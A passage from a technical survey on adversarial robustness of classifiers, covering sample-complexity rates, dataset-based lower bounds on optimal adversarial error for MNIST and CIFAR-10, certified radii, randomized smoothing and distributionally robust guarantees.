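- η has smoothness β. For β ≤ 1, this means that η changes by at most a constant times s^β when a coordinate changes by s. For larger β, the condition applies to a derivative of η.
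- Few inputs are nearly undecided. The probability that η(x) lies within t of ½ is at most a constant times t^α, where α is called the margin exponent.
- The inputs fill the whole unit cube, with a density between two positive constants.

They also require αβ ≤ d and α·min(β, 1) ≤ 1. The best possible worst-case excess error is then of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ψ(r),

where ψ(r) is the cost of an attack with straight-line budget r. The first term is the classical rate for learning without an attacker. For α = 1, it falls to 0.1 at roughly these sample sizes, ignoring constants:

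| Smoothness β | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^6 | 10^51 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 10^26 |
| 5 | 100 | 10^11 |
| 10 | 32 | 10^6 |

For any fixed smoothness β, the required sample size still grows exponentially with the dimension d. It stays at 10^6 as d rises only if β rises in proportion to d.

Smoothness can also differ between coordinates. The paper states its rate for this case using the harmonic mean of the smoothness values β₁, …, β_d. Dividing through by that mean gives n^(−(1+α)/(2+D)), where D = 1/β₁ + … + 1/β_d acts as an effective dimension. If ten of 100 coordinates have smoothness 1 and the other ninety have smoothness 90, D is 11. For α = 1, the sample size for a term of 0.1 then drops from 10^51 to about 3 million. The learner need not know the β_j. Zhang and colleagues choose the amount of smoothing in each direction by testing on held-out data, and they still reach the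 optimal rate when α times the harmonic mean is below d.

The attack term depends on neither n nor d, up to constants. If β is the smoothness in the roughest direction, the term is of order r when αβ > 1, with an extra logarithm in some cases where αβ = 1. When αβ < 1, it is of the larger order r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)). This exponent comes from small islands where η rises just above ½. On an island of width h, η can exceed ½ by about h^β. A classifier that ignores the island adds about h^(β+1) to its ordinary error. A classifier that labels the island "first" creates a boundary, and the attacker can push inputs within r of that boundary across it. The two increases in error are equal when h is about r^(1/(β+1)), and a function η with many islands of this width gives the stated rate. For β = 1 and α = ½, the attack term is r^(3/4), or about 0.11 at r = 0.05.

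Zhang and colleagues compare this with Xing and colleagues' result for attacks fixed in advance, without knowledge of the learned classifier. For such attacks, the attack term is only r^(β(1+α)) when β ≤ 1, or r^(3/2) in the same example. For regression, which predicts a number instead of a label, Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, also find an ordinary rate plus an attack term. Classification requires more smoothing than regression against the same attack because a small change to the input can flip a label.

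In all of these classification rates, "excess" means the learned classifier's adversarial error minus the ordinary Bayes error. This difference includes error from perturbations that no classifier could avoid, so in the worst case ψ(r) remains even if the distribution is known. For equally likely classes, the optimal adversarial error exceeds the Bayes error by ½(TV − TV_{2r}), so the theorem implies that TV_{2r} is within order ψ(r) of ordinary total variation. Learning a classifier and measuring its adversarial error on fresh inputs gives a lower bound on TV_{2r}, and the gap is at most on the order of the sum of the two terms. The theorem does not show that this gap vanishes as n grows with the budget fixed.

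The assumption that inputs fill the cube describes photographs poorly. Zhang and colleagues' test on real data uses three measurements of cell nuclei from 569 breast tumours. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.08, their classifier misclassifies 6.4% of test cases, compared with 8.9% for nearest neighbours after adversarial pruning and 6.8% for a neural network with adversarial training.

Morris and colleagues bound the distance between decision boundaries, also assuming well-behaved densities and exponentially large samples. Their proof needs n of order r^(−Cd), with C between 3/2 and 3, which is at least 10^150 examples for r = 0.1 and d = 100. Their bound does not estimate TV_ε.

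### Simple sets and one-dimensional projections

By the dual form, TV_ε is the largest value of P(U) − Q(U^ε) over all closed sets U. If we allow only a simple family of sets, sample frequencies become accurate for the whole family at once. Half-spaces are the natural first choice. For a unit vector w and straight-line distance, the half-space of points with w·x ≥ b gives

P(w·X ≥ b) − Q(w·Y ≥ b − ε).

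We can estimate the maximum over all w and b with an error of order √(d/n), so a sample size proportional to the dimension is enough. This maximum is a lower bound on TV_ε because it covers fewer sets. The bound can show that some classifier is robust, but not that every classifier must fail. Bhagoji and colleagues use linear classifiers this way for Gaussian data, where the bound is exact.

Harel and Mannor propose projecting the data onto random lines. They draw several random unit vectors w, compute the matching estimate for the numbers w·x in each class, and keep the largest result. A projection never increases straight-line distances, so every pair within ε stays within ε, and the projected value is again at most TV_ε. (In the maximum norm this fails, because a shift of ε in every coordinate can move the projection by √d·ε.) If TV_ε = 0, their Theorem 9 bounds the largest projected estimate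 by

√(2 ln(2m(2^{1/ε} − 2)/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where m is the number of projections. The dimension does not appear in this formula, but it should. The projection of a unit cube can be √d long, so an interval count of 1/ε has to become √d/ε. The proof also relies on the faulty box-counting theorem. In one dimension the matching estimate does converge, and a sample of order √d/(εη²) is enough for an error of η on a single line.

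Projecting P and Q onto random lines can easily miss a difference between them. Suppose that P and Q are point masses in 100 dimensions. If they are 5ε apart, about 4% of random directions keep them more than ε apart, so 100 directions will almost certainly include a suitable one. If they are 2ε apart, fewer than one direction in a million does. In that case, projection avoids the exponential number of samples but requires a number of random directions that is itself exponential in the dimension. Searching for the best direction, as with half-spaces, avoids the need to try so many random ones.

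Even the best projection may show almost none of the difference between two distributions. Let P be uniform on the sphere of radius 1 in 100 dimensions and Q uniform on the sphere of radius 3 with the same centre. The spheres are 2 apart, so TV₁ = 1, and a ball of radius 2 separates the classes perfectly against an attacker with a budget of ½. In any direction w, the projection of Q has the same distribution as three times the projection of P. If we pair each projected value v with 3v, the pair is more than 1 apart only when |v| exceeds ½. By the cap bound this happens with probability below 10^−6, so every projection and every half-space gives a value below 10^−6. Harel and Mannor's Theorem 10 guarantees that projections detect a difference only if some projection shows one. That condition holds here, but the difference is too small to be useful. Allowing balls as well as half-spaces would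 detect the difference in this example, but we would have to know which shapes to try.

### Penalised and smoothed distances

With the entropic penalty mentioned earlier, TV_ε becomes the minimum over couplings of

Pr(d(X, Y) > ε) + λ · KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the coupling from the independent pairing of P and Q, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the sphere with P = Q we can calculate it exactly. If a cap of radius ε covers a fraction c of the sphere, symmetry gives

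−λ ln(c + (1 − c)e^(−1/λ)).

The true TV_ε is 0. For d = 100 and ε = 1, the penalised cost is above 0.999 at λ = 0.1, between 0.75 and 0.87 at λ = 0.05, and between 0.15 and 0.17 at λ = 0.01.

The penalised cost of two samples is at least their matching estimate, which averages at least 0.998 with 5,000 points per class. At λ = 0.1 this sample value is very accurate, but only because the penalised cost of the underlying distributions is also close to 1. At λ = 0.01 the distributions' penalised cost is closer to TV_ε, and the sample value is off by more than 0.8. The dimension-free rates for entropic transport hold at a fixed λ, and their constants grow quickly as λ shrinks.

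Smoothing adds random noise to the data from both classes. Adding the same noise to both points of a coupled pair leaves their distance unchanged, so the smoothed value is a lower bound on TV_ε. Estimating it can still require exponentially many samples when the noise is moderate. For example, if we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every coordinate of the hard examples on the corners of the cube in 3,072 dimensions, then with probability above 99.8%, no coordinate of a point moves by more than 0.25. Points from different corners therefore stay more than 0.5 apart in the maximum norm. At ε = 0.5, the smoothed value is 0 when the classes are equal and at least 0.99 when they are disjoint. Telling these cases apart still requires a sample large enough to contain the same corner twice, on the order of 2^1536 points.

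## What a robustness limit computed from a dataset proves

A robustness limit is a lower bound on the adversarial error of every classifier. The matching estimate T gives such a limit for any dataset. If a maximum matching pairs M of the n points in each class with points in the other class within distance 2r, the limit at attack budget r is ½(1 − T) = M/(2n). This limit is exact for the dataset itself. A positive limit also proves something about new images from the same source, though a limit of zero proves almost nothing about them.

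### The first experiment

Bhagoji and colleagues computed limits for three collections of small images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. From each, they took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7, which are handwritten 3s and 7s in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They matched images within 2r of each other because the attacker could move each image a straight-line distance of up to r.

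Bhagoji and colleagues compared the limits with neural networks after adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked versions of its training images. Without an attacker, the networks correctly classified 99.9% of the images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% of those from CIFAR-10. Under attack, their error exceeded the limit, and the gap widened as the attacker's budget grew, most of all for CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging beyond a budget of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. They suspect that the attacker can then bring a large share of the images close to the decision boundary.

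For an attacker who may change every colour value by up to r, the limit was almost always 0 until r reached 0.5, where it jumped to ½. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so at r = 0.5 the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

With straight-line distance, CIFAR-10 needed a much larger budget than the other two collections to push the limit to ½. Bhagoji and colleagues infer that the CIFAR-10 classes are better separated, but part of the difference comes from image size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an MNIST image 784, so the same change to every value covers about twice the straight-line distance in CIFAR-10. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports the average distance from an image to the nearest image of another class. Averaged over the ten classes, this distance is 6.0 for MNIST and 9.5 for CIFAR-10.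 Dividing by the square root of the number of values gives 0.21 for MNIST and 0.17 for CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 classes are slightly closer together relative to image size.

Sparse sampling could also explain the result. In 3,072 dimensions, 2,000 points per class may have no close neighbours even if the classes overlap, as in the example of two identical classes on a sphere. The earlier check for sparse sampling could test this by matching two sets of 2,000 cats. If cats remained unmatched with other cats at the same budgets as with horses, the low limit would reflect the sample size and not a difference between cats and horses.

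### A guarantee in one direction

As shown earlier, the matching estimate falls t or more below TV_{2r} with probability at most exp(−n t²), in any dimension. Setting this probability equal to δ gives t = √(ln(1/δ)/n). With probability at least 1 − δ, TV_{2r} is then less than T + t. Since the optimal adversarial error is ½(1 − TV_{2r}),

optimal adversarial error ≥ measured limit − ½√(ln(1/δ)/n).

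For 95% confidence, the margin on the right depends on n as follows:

| Points per class | Margin | Fewest matched pairs that prove a positive error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.122 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 55 |
| 2,000 | 0.019 | 78 |
| 5,000 | 0.012 | 123 |

With 2,000 images per class, a measured limit of 0.10 proves that every classifier, including any invented later, has an adversarial error of at least 0.08 on new images from the same source. This holds regardless of the number of colour values per image.

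A second proof does not depend on the number of classes or the existence of midpoints, which explains why the guarantee is so general. The classifier that is optimal for the two distributions does not depend on the sample, so its failures on the 2n points are independent, and their average probability is the optimal adversarial error. By Hoeffding's inequality, its failure rate on the sample exceeds this error by the margin or more with probability at most δ. The measured limit is the lowest failure rate that any classifier reaches on the sample, so it cannot exceed this classifier's failure rate, and the same bound applies to it.

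For small limits, a binomial calculation gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the matching contains ten pairs among 2,000 images per class. The optimal classifier then fails on at least ten of the 4,000 images. If its true error were 0.13% or less, this would happen in fewer than 5% of samples, so ten pairs are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error is above 0.13%.

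The margin applies to one budget chosen in advance. Someone who computes the limit at 20 budgets and wants all 20 statements to hold together with 95% confidence must replace δ with δ/20, which raises the margin for n = 2,000 from 0.019 to 0.027. An algorithm that stops before it finds a maximum matching reports too few pairs, so its limit is too low but still valid.

If the measured limit is 0, the inequality implies only that the optimal error is at least −0.019, which is true of any error. A limit of 0 is also not indirect evidence for a robust classifier. In the earlier examples on the corners of a high-dimensional cube, the optimal error is ½ in the equal case and 0 in the disjoint case, but a moderate sample from either gives a limit of 0 almost every time. Observing that limit is therefore not evidence about which case produced the data.

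### Where the samples come from

The guarantee assumes independent draws, but only the size of its margin depends on that assumption. The mean of the measured limit is at most the optimal error even for dependent samples, provided that each image on its own has the right distribution. MNIST images are not fully independent, because the dataset contains many digits from each writer and one person's sevens resemble each other. If a dataset consists of 250 independent groups of equal size, each with equally many images of both classes, the margin is √(ln(1/δ)/500), or 0.077 with 95% confidence, however many images each group contains.

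The guarantee also covers only the population the dataset came from. If the makers of a dataset removed ambiguous photographs, the limit applies to photographs that would pass the same filter, and the optimal error on all photographs may be higher.

In *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, Pydi and Jog computed limits for classes 3 and 5 of CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, under both straight-line attacks and attacks on every colour value. They conclude from the positive limits that no classifier can be completely accurate under attack, even on the training set. This is correct, and it also holds for new images wherever a limit exceeds the margin.

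The one-sided guarantee holds for their limits on images with added Gaussian noise because, averaged over all possible samples, a noisy sample has the same distribution as the noisy population. But noise can only make the classes harder to tell apart, so a positive limit for noisy images does not imply a positive limit for clean ones.

### Gaps between image classes

A prominent argument has the opposite kind of conclusion, that robust and accurate classifiers exist because the classes in image datasets lie far apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports the smallest distance between two images with different labels in each of four datasets, where distance is the largest difference in any colour value.

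| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

All these distances are more than twice the usual budget, so the attacker cannot move two differently labelled images in the data to the same point. Yang and colleagues first set aside a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In SVHN, they set aside three of 73,257 examples.

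They combine these measurements with a theorem. If the sets of possible inputs for different classes lie more than 2r apart, a classifier that assigns every point to the nearest set has no adversarial error at budget r. This is because an attacked input is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy are compatible in principle, and that the loss of accuracy seen in practice comes from current training methods. As evidence, they report that the three most robust training methods they tested do much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, narrows this gap for two of the methods.

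The theorem is correct, but it applies to all possible inputs, and the measurements cover only a sample. The measured limit is 0 for every pair of classes exactly when the classes in the sample are more than 2r apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. They argue that close images from different classes, if they exist, are at least too rare to appear in the test sets. They draw the stronger conclusion about the distribution only by assuming that the data are representative of all possible inputs. They also cite zero limits that others had computed with optimal transport, but these add little evidence because they come from the same kind of data and have the same bias.

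Such a gap implies little, as an artificial dataset shows. We fill 50,000 images of CIFAR-10's size with random colour values and give each image one of ten labels at random. With probability above 99.99%, all pairs of images with different labels are more than 0.9 apart, which is over four times the gap in CIFAR-10 and almost 30 times the usual budget. But because the labels are random, every classifier has an error of 90% on new images, even without an attacker.

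None of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 lies within 0.062, twice the usual budget, of a training image with a different label. This implies, with 95% confidence, that a new photograph has less than a 0.03% chance of lying that close to one. But the result covers only the neighbourhoods of the 50,000 training images, and the random images would pass the same test.

A robustness limit computed from a dataset also does not provide a robust classifier. Replacing the sets of all possible inputs in the theorem with the training images gives the nearest-neighbour classifier. That classifier is guaranteed to resist an attack on a new image if the nearest training image of the right class is more than 2r closer than the nearest one of any other class. The measured gaps give a lower bound on the distance to other classes but no upper bound on the distance to the right class.

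There are better reasons to think that robust classifiers exist for photographs than for random noise. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) offers human vision as proof, since people recognise objects accurately and small changes to an image do not affect their judgement. This is the right kind of evidence because human vision is an actual classifier, although searching for the worst attack is harder on a person than on a network.

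The same paper proves that a robust classifier can exist without being learnable from samples. It constructs a family of distributions, each of which has a classifier that makes no errors even under attack. The sign of the last coordinate always gives the label, so a linear classifier that is perfect on unaltered data is easy to learn, but it is not robust. A robust classifier has to rely on the other coordinates, which determine the label through an arbitrary yes-or-no function on the corners of a hypercube. A sample reveals this function only at the corners it contains. So even if the optimal adversarial error on photographs were known to be 0, current networks would not necessarily be failing to reach it because of their training methods.

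### A bracket for the optimal error

An upper bound on the optimal adversarial error requires an actual classifier, whose adversarial error can't be below the optimum. We can measure that error accurately on fresh test images in any dimension. Together, the measured limit and the classifier's error give an interval that contains the optimal error.

For example, suppose that a matching of 2,000 training images per class finds 400 pairs, so the measured limit is 0.10. A network fails on 18% of 2,000 fresh test images, half from each class. To get 95% confidence for the whole interval, we allow each end a 2.5% chance of being wrong:

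- The lower end is 0.10 − ½√(ln 40/2000) = 0.079.
- The upper end is 0.18 + √(ln 40/4000) = 0.210.

The optimal adversarial error therefore lies between 7.9% and 21.0%, and TV_{2r} lies between 0.58 and 0.84. The two margins account for 5 of the 13 percentage points between the ends. The other 8 come from the bias of the matching, the shortcomings of the network, or both, and we can't tell from the interval how much each contributes. More images would raise the lower end on average, and a better network would lower the upper end.

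The upper end is valid only if the measured error includes every image that some permitted move could make the network mislabel. An attack program can miss such moves, which is why Bhagoji and colleagues point out that their networks' measured errors are lower bounds. Those errors are therefore unsuitable for the upper end. A certified error can be used instead, because it counts every image as a failure unless there is a proof that no permitted move succeeds.

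Dai and colleagues give both ends of the range, the limit and the certified error, for the full ten-class problems. Their limits are 0 at all the budgets below, and the certified errors come from the best models on a public leaderboard at the time.

| Dataset | Budget (straight-line) | Measured limit | Best certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0 | 0.27 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0 | 0.44 |
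| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Dai and colleagues say the limit of 0 is achievable for these datasets and attribute the gap to current methods. A classifier with no errors on the dataset exists, but it may just memorise the images by giving the right label to everything within r of each one. For new images, the last row implies only that the optimal error is between 0 and about 0.8, while guessing among ten classes would give 0.9.

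### More than two classes

With three or more classes, matching pairs is no longer enough, because the attacker may be able to move images of several classes to the same point. Dai and colleagues therefore compute the limit with a linear program. The classifier may randomise, and q_v is the probability that it labels image v correctly under the worst attack. If the attacker can move a set of images from different classes to the same point, their values q_v add up to at most 1, since the label probabilities at that point add up to 1. The program maximises the average of q_v under these constraints, and the limit is 1 minus the maximum.

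For example, consider three images from three classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle. If the sides are 1.9r long, every two images have a point within r of both, but no point is within r of all three. The best classifier is right with probability ½ on each image. It has to randomise to achieve this, because a classifier that gives every point a fixed label can be right on only one of the three images. If the sides are at most √3·r, about 1.73r, the centre is within r of all three images, and the best average probability of being right falls to ⅓.

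The number of possible constraints grows quickly, so Dai and colleagues also compute limits that ignore larger groups of images. Leaving out constraints can only lower the limit, so the result remains valid. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, the calculation took about three minutes with pairs alone and almost three hours with groups of up to three. With groups of four, it did not finish within a day. At small budgets, the larger groups hardly change the limit. At a budget of 3, including CIFAR-10's 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four does not change it at all.

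In experiments with three classes and 1,000 images per class, the gap between the limit and the error of trained networks was wider than for two classes. On aeroplanes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, a strong adversarial training method could not get the error on the training images much below 0.6 at a budget where the limit is close to 0. Random guessing gives 0.67. Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget tested. At a budget of 3, Dai and colleagues also removed the images that even the optimal classifier could not always label correctly. Training on the rest raised the error on the full dataset from 0.57 to 0.64. Since the limit is exact for the training data, these results show that the networks fail to fit that data, but not how much better a network could do on new images.

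The second proof of the one-sided guarantee also works for more than two classes. With N independent labelled images in total, the margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) regardless of the number of classes. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the margin is 0.005 with 95% confidence.

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim published another multiclass theory in 2023 that also covers continuous distributions. They relate the optimal error to a transport problem involving all the classes at once. Their algorithm for this problem is approximate, Dai and colleagues note, because it adds an entropic penalty and reaches the true value only as the penalty goes to zero.

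### How the limit changes with the sample size

Dai and colleagues also computed limits for the digits 1, 4 and 7 of MNIST with different numbers of images.

| Budget | First 1,000 training images per class | Test set, about 1,000 per class | Full training set, about 6,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 | 0.0045 |
| 2.5 | 0.0193 | 0.0149 | 0.0260 |
| 3 | 0.0877 | 0.0773 | 0.1098 |
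| 3.5 | 0.2283 | 0.2181 | 0.2587 |

The two smaller samples give similar limits, as the theory predicts for samples of equal size, which have the same bias. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that either limit is accurate. The full training set, with six times as many images, gives a higher limit at every budget, as the theory also predicts. The increase is 13% at a budget of 3.5, 25% at 3, 35% at 2.5, and more than 100% at 2. The smaller samples thus miss a larger share of the error at small budgets, where close pairs are rare. The limit would probably rise further with more digits, but the table does not show how far.

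If we treat the digits as independent, the guarantee applies. The full training set has about 18,800 images of these three digits, so the margin is 0.009. At a budget of 3, every classifier therefore has an adversarial error of at least 10% on such digits. With only the first 1,000 images per class, the proven lower bound would have been about 6.5%.

### Other loss functions

Networks usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability the network gives the correct label. Cross-entropy is never smaller than the probability of a wrong label, so a limit on the error is also a limit on the cross-entropy, but often a loose one. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, derive exact limits for a wide class of convex losses. For cross-entropy with a hard attack budget,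 the program has the same constraints as the linear program of Dai and colleagues, but minimises the average of −ln q_v instead of 1 − q_v. A family of losses with a parameter α runs from the ordinary error at α = 0 to cross-entropy at α = 1.

García Trillos and García Trillos tested their method on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 of MNIST, with 50 images per class. The limits rose with the budget and with α. Restricting interactions to at most two or three classes made little difference at small budgets. With the maximum norm, the limits rose in steps because the distances between images cluster around certain values. For cross-entropy in this norm, the solver did not converge at large budgets.

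The average of a measured limit over all samples is at most the true optimum for these losses too, by the second proof above. The margin is larger because cross-entropy has no upper bound, and a single image can dominate the average. We can control this by mixing the optimal classifier with guessing. If it guesses among K labels with probability λ, its loss on any image is at most ln(K/λ) and rises by at most −ln(1 − λ). With K = 4, λ = 0.1 and 200 images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

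3.69 · √(ln 20/400) + 0.11 = 0.42

with 95% confidence. Pure guessing has a loss of ln 4 = 1.39, so 50 images per class can prove a positive loss for new images only at budgets that confuse many of the digits.

### The attacker's side

An optimal coupling is also an attack plan, which moves the two images in each pair within 2r of each other to their midpoint. Dohmatob gives an algorithm that computes this plan by matching samples, without access to any classifier. In a remark entitled "No Free lunch for the attacker", he notes that the computed plan converges to the optimal one as slowly as the estimate of TV does. The attacker is limited by the same sparse data, and if no two sampled images lie within 2r of each other, the matching yields no attack, even when the two classes overlap completely. The computed plan also covers only the sampled images, so the attacker still has to extend it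 to new ones.

Assumptions about the data can help the attacker, just as they help with estimation. Dohmatob also considers plans that add one fixed vector to every image of a class. For the two parallel segments at distance ε in the plane, the optimal attack moves every point by ε/2 towards the other segment, which makes the classes identical. Matching finds no pairs in samples from these segments, however large the samples. An attacker who considers only fixed shifts needs just two numbers and can estimate them from the difference between the sample means.

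Dohmatob suggests that defenders also use the optimal plan, by training a classifier in the ordinary way on data the plan has altered. But when the measured limit is 0, leaving the data unchanged is an optimal plan for the sample, so this training may add no robustness.

The large number of samples needed also does little to protect a classifier that is already in use. An attacker needs the universal plan only to fool every possible classifier at once, for instance when the images must be altered before anyone has chosen a classifier. To fool one known classifier, the attacker only has to find one successful move for each image, which requires no knowledge of P or Q.

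## Certificates for one classifier and for shifted distributions

Many published robustness guarantees are weaker than a limit on all classifiers. Some apply to a single classifier, and others describe how a classifier performs when the data distribution changes. Most of them don't require estimating TV_ε, so they avoid the exponential growth in the number of samples.

### The certified radius of one input

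A certified radius for an input x is a distance within which a classifier provably gives every point the same label as x. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to calculate one from a network's scores. The network gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the scores, so that moving the input a distance s changes the vector of scores by at most Ls. The gap between any two scores then changes by at most √2·Ls, and no other class can overtake the winner within a distance of

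(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L).

With L = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.35. The calculation needs no data except x, so it has no sample size that could depend on the dimension. It does not show that the label at x is right, and if the network is wrong there, it stays wrong throughout the certified radius.

In practice, a small L is hard to obtain. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a valid L, but for ordinary networks it is so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Designers therefore build networks from layers that never increase distances, and train them to produce large gaps between scores.

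Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. As *RRISE* (2026) explains, if the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate and the winning class has probability p > ½, moving the input by a straight-line distance of less than σΦ⁻¹(p) cannot change the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. We don't know p, but we can replace it with a lower confidence bound computed from the votes.

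These votes are a sample, but a computer generates the noise, so we can collect as many votes as we want. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and an error probability of 0.001. If all 10,000 votes agree, the standard calculation gives a radius of 3.20σ in any dimension. With 100,000 copies, unanimous votes raise this only to 3.81σ. Certifying 50,000 images with up to 100,000 copies each took over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE*.

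### Certified accuracy on a test set

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. As with the adversarial error of a fixed classifier, Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 10,000 independent test inputs, it bounds the difference between the observed share and its true value by

√(ln 40 / 20,000) = 0.014

with 95% confidence, whatever the dimension. The same margin holds at all radii simultaneously. We can assign each test input its certified radius if the label is right and −1 if it is wrong. Certified accuracy at r is then the share of these numbers that are at least r, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error of all such shares at once. For randomized smoothing, we must also allow for invalid certificates, which add at most 0.001 to the expected share if each has an error probability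 of 0.001.

The following results are for CIFAR-10. The first two rows come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which builds large networks from layers that preserve distances. The other two come from a comparison in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025).

| Network | Distance | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
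|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, trained with extra generated images | straight-line | 92.7% | 81.7% at 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255, 55.8% at 108/255 |
| LipNeXt, without extra images | straight-line | 85.0% | 73.2% at 36/255, 58.8% at 72/255, 43.3% at 108/255 |
| STAPS | maximum norm | 79.8% | 62.7% at 2/255 |
| IBP | maximum norm | 48.9% | 35.3% at 8/255 |

Small differences between such results may be due to chance. With extra generated images, the best earlier network in Hu and colleagues' comparison reaches 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5% at the three radii, so LipNeXt gains 3.4, 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points. When two fixed networks are tested on the same 10,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 2.7 points for the difference. Only the 3.4-point gain exceeds this margin, although accounting for how often the two networks disagree could give a smaller one.

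The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under known attacks, as *LiST* (2026) points out. For the IBP network in the last row, these bounds are 35.3% and 35.4%, and the sampling error of 1.4 points is much larger than the gap between them.

The dimension does affect how large a change to each colour value a certificate covers. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves it a straight-line distance of 111/255. A certificate for straight-line distances up to 108/255 therefore covers changes to all the values at once only up to just under 2/255 each. A larger test set would not raise this limit, because it follows from the geometry.

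### Choosing the classifier on the same data

Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the classifier does not depend on the test inputs. A classifier that memorises the training images, for example, can have 100% certified accuracy on them and still do no better than guessing on new ones.

Selecting the classifier with the best test result is less harmful if we fix the K candidates in advance, because we can then divide the permitted error probability by K. For 10,000 test inputs, this raises the margin from 0.014 to 0.023 for K = 1,000 and to 0.030 for K = 1,000,000. But this correction does not cover researchers who look at the test results and then design the next classifier, as they have done with CIFAR-10 for years.

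New test data solve the problem. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) fixed its evaluation protocol before running its model on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,021 images. Smoothing with ordinary Gaussian noise gave a certified accuracy of 39% at a Euclidean radius of 0.3 and 24% at 0.5. With so few images, the margin of error is 0.030.

Some learning methods allow a guarantee without test data. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) proves one for support vector regression. This method predicts a number y from an input u by drawing a band of half-width γ around a fitted function. Each data point comes with a region of points that the attacker can turn it into. The adversarial risk is the probability that some part of a new point's region lies outside the band. During training, the learner replaces each region with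 finitely many points and looks for a narrow band that contains most of them.

After training, we count the data points that meet at least one of two conditions:

- Part of the point's region lies outside the band.
- One of the points that replaced its region during training lies exactly on the edge of the band.

The first condition counts errors on the training data, and the second measures how closely the band has adapted to that data. Let s be the total and N the number of training points. For any chosen confidence level, Campi and colleagues calculate lower and upper bounds from s and N alone, and prove that the adversarial risk lies between them with that confidence. As N grows, both bounds approach s/N.

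In their example with N = 500 and 99.99% confidence, a band trained without an attacker has s = 24, which puts its adversarial risk between 1.6% and 11%. Training with five points per region widens γ from 0.377 to 0.426 and lowers s to 7, so the adversarial risk is at most 5.5%.

The theorem assumes that the data points are independent draws from one distribution and that y has a density for any given u. The lower bound also requires the points used in training to lie inside the attacker's regions. The distribution can otherwise be anything. The dimension does not appear in the bounds, but it can still affect them through s. A very flexible predictor may have all N points on or outside the edge, in which case s = N and the upper bound is 1. Campi and colleagues extend the result to other methods that learn by relaxed optimisation, but the theorem for regression does not apply to the networks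 in the table above.

### Balls of distributions

A certificate against distribution shift bounds a classifier's expected loss for every distribution in some set. The usual set is a transport ball, which contains all distributions that we can reach from a central one at a transport cost of at most R. Let ℓ(z) be the loss on a labelled example z, and let c(z, z′) be the cost of moving z to z′. For every λ > 0 and every distribution Q in the ball around P,

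E_Q[ℓ] ≤ λR + E_P[max over z′ of (ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′))].

To prove this, we couple an example z from P with an example z′ from Q at the lowest total transport cost. By the definition of the maximum, ℓ(z′) is at most the expression in square brackets plus λc(z, z′), and the mean of c(z, z′) is at most R. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, use the fact that the best λ makes the resulting bound an equality. If moves up to the attack budget have zero cost and all others are forbidden, the worst expected loss over the ball is the adversarial loss.

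Some people set R to the size of the shift or attack they want to withstand, so it stays fixed as the sample grows. Others make R large enough that the ball around the sample contains P with high probability. When it does, the worst loss over the ball is an upper bound on the true expected loss of every classifier, even one chosen on the same data.

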